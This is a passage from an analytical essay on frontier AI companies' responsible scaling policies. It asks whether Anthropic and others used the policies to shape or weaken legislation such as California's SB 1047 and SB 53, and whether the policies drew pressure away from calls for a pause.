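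Leahy and Gabe's account of private conversations is secondhand, and they had a campaign to promote. But they describe a plausible way for a policy to weaken the case for a halt without anyone intending it, because people who would rather not stop AI can support something that sounds responsible instead. Their charge of lying is weaker. One reader answered that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without lying, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. Karnofsky and Christiano met that condition. Leahy and Gabe called Christiano "the loudest silence", but he wrote in his October post that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately.

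### What did the companies tell governments?

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, Amodei described scaling policies as a prototype for regulation and denied that they were a substitute for it. He said he did not want Anthropic's policy written into law as it stood, and that governments should take the best parts of each company's policy and build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". A few days later, Anthropic repeated in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that its policy was "crucially, not" an alternative to regulation.

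Anthropic also treated voluntary policies as a stopgap. In *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), it said every frontier developer should adopt one, but that enforceable rules were also needed because society would want proof that companies kept their promises. It asked governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026. By then California and New York had passed laws requiring disclosure, but Congress had passed no comparable law.

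The policies also gave Anthropic a reason to want flexible law. The company wrote in the same piece that any mechanism should be flexible because good practice was still changing, and it had made a similar argument in its July 2024 letter about SB 1047. In that letter, Anthropic said it had applied its own policy to two major launches and found it effective and "a reasonable burden", which supported a legal duty to have such a plan. It also compared these plans to "wet clay" to argue against letting the state judge whether a plan was good enough. The two arguments are compatible, since a method can be useful before anyone knows how to grade it. Together, though, they support a law under which the company decides what is safe.

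In the letter, Anthropic also asked lawmakers to remove the deletion of a model's weights as a legal remedy. It called deletion "an extreme remedy" because it could destroy an asset that took enormous time and resources to create, and proposed that courts instead order the developer to keep a minimal number of copies under strong security. Three months later, Anthropic said in its revised policy that it would delete a dangerous model if it could not secure it. Anthropic was willing to promise a drastic measure that it did not want a state to be able to order. It could respond that it understands its models better than a judge does, and that a state might order deletion when securing the weights would be enough. But critics have a point when they say that voluntary promises are easier to make than legal ones.

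At a government summit in San Francisco in November 2024, Amodei said, "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," but urged care about how to do it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). He was commenting on a system in which Anthropic and OpenAI submitted models to government testers by agreement. Mandatory testing would have gone further than the legal disclosure requirements Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

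Google has gone furthest toward making a company's own policy the legal standard. Its June 2026 proposal to audit each developer against that developer's own framework would create a binding rule, but each developer would set its own requirements.

The claim that companies used their policies to oppose legislation is true of Anthropic in a limited sense. Anthropic cited its policy to argue for a weaker law than SB 1047, but did not argue that the policy made a law unnecessary. Its best defense is that it also told lawmakers where its approach was weak. In October 2024 it warned that under a pure disclosure rule "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices", and said that regulators might specify the standards a policy must meet. The best reply is that SB 53, the frontier-safety bill Anthropic endorsed the next year, set no such standards. Anthropic did not propose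 giving the government power to block models until 2026.

The verdict would be harsher if letters or meeting notes showed that a company or its trade association had told a legislator no bill was needed because scaling policies already existed. The records most worth checking are those of OpenAI, Google and their trade groups from the debates over SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### How much of a scaling policy became law?

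In October 2023 the British government became the first to take up the idea, publishing a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling" but creating no duty to follow them. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares Anthropic's policy with that list. The largest developers published safety policies for the UK summit. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On the UK Summit* because it let outsiders compare companies and press governments "to fix issues or enshrine progress".

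California was the first state to turn part of the idea into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July version of the bill, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The table compares the five parts of METR's 2023 proposal with that version, including the committee's proposed changes.

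| Part of a scaling policy | What the July 2025 bill required | What it left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Publish the capability thresholds | Where to set them |
| Evaluation | Describe the tests, including those for models in internal use | Which tests to run and what counts as passing |
| Protections | Describe the safeguards and how the developer judges them | Which safeguards, and how strong |
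| Response | Explain the decision to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Whether to stop |
| Accountability | Report serious incidents, make no materially false statements, undergo yearly audits from 2030 | When to change the plan, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days |

The biggest difference from SB 1047 is in the row on response. The 2024 bill would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, while the July 2025 text only called for developers to explain their reasoning. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

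Suppose a developer states in its plan that its filters will block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. Under the July text, if the developer knew its filters blocked only 80%, it could not keep claiming 99%. But it could lower the target to 80% and publish a justification. It would then comply with the law while letting through 20 times as many dangerous requests as its original plan allowed.

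The final law left out the audits, but it still mattered because companies could previously abandon their policies quietly or never write one. Of the rules that followed Anthropic's policy, Europe's Code of Practice comes closest to imposing a duty to stop, but each signatory decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

In February 2026, Anthropic cited the California and New York laws and the European code as evidence that its policy had worked. Encouraging such disclosure rules "was exactly what our RSP had set out to do," it wrote. That was part of its aim, but Amodei had asked governments in 2023 for testing regimes with oversight, and METR had expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies set for themselves. US state lawmakers adopted the parts of a scaling policy that require a company to explain itself but left out the part that requires it to stop. Anthropic removed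 that part from its own policy five months after Newsom signed SB 53, and no state law replaced it.

Karnofsky's 2026 explanation was that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. By 2025 companies were already writing plans, running tests and publishing some of the results, so a legislature could require all of this without burdening them much. No developer had shown that it could stop training at a published threshold and survive commercially. If Karnofsky is right, voluntary policies become law only as far as companies have put them into practice, which is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to get a pause this way.

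### Did the policies take the pressure off governments?

Anthropic hoped its first policy would help bring about binding limits. It expected the policy to force its own teams to build safeguards, encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, and produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act. It was counting on governments to help with the highest levels of danger.

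Anthropic says its plan worked best inside the industry. It built better filters than it would otherwise have had, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company says its effort to build agreement mostly failed, because ambiguous test results left it with only "a weak external case" for others to act.

This failure gives critics their best argument about the policies' effect. A conditional commitment postpones the demand for action until a test shows danger, so if the tests never give a clear answer, the demand never comes. A campaign for immediate limits does not have to wait for a result. The policies may also have drawn effort away from such campaigns. In the argument over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, one critic guessed that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and money had gone into tests and commitments of this kind, though others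 thought the critic overstated the shift.

Even so, governments probably would not have done much more without the policies. The pause letter had asked for six months, and by the time METR published its proposal in late September 2023, those months had passed without any leading lab pausing or any government imposing a moratorium. Nearly a year after Anthropic's policy appeared, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which centered on a required safety plan much like a scaling policy. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. Karnofsky argued in 2026 that there had been far less political will for conditional limits than he had hoped, and even less for an immediate pause.

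Britain is the best place to look for a direct effect, because the companies promoted their policies at a summit where governments were deciding what to endorse. Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, says in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that all the major labs were pushing for scaling policies, which in its view would let them scale without limits. The group claims to have kept any endorsement of the policies out of the summit's communiqué, and says that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked. If the group's account of its own success is accurate, the policies threatened the case for a halt, but a few weeks of campaigning were enough to counter that threat.

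A pessimist might still think the policies did more harm than good, even if their effect on governments was small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law able to stop training would reduce the risk ten times as much as a disclosure law. If the policies made disclosure laws 50 percentage points more likely, lowering the chance of the stronger law by more than 5 points would outweigh that gain. If the stronger law reduced the risk 100 times as much, a drop of more than half a point would outweigh it. Nobody could detect a change that small in the odds of a law, so people who disagree about how much disclosure is worth will go on disagreeing about the policies.

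The claim that the policies weakened pressure for law is therefore unproven. The policies probably mattered less to legislators than to people who already feared AI and had to choose what to campaign for. Successive drafts of the summit's communiqué would show whether governments had planned to endorse the policies. Staff memos from Newsom's office, or from the Senate offices behind the 2023 licensing outline, would be better evidence. A memo showing that an official dropped a binding rule because companies already had scaling policies would largely prove the critics right.
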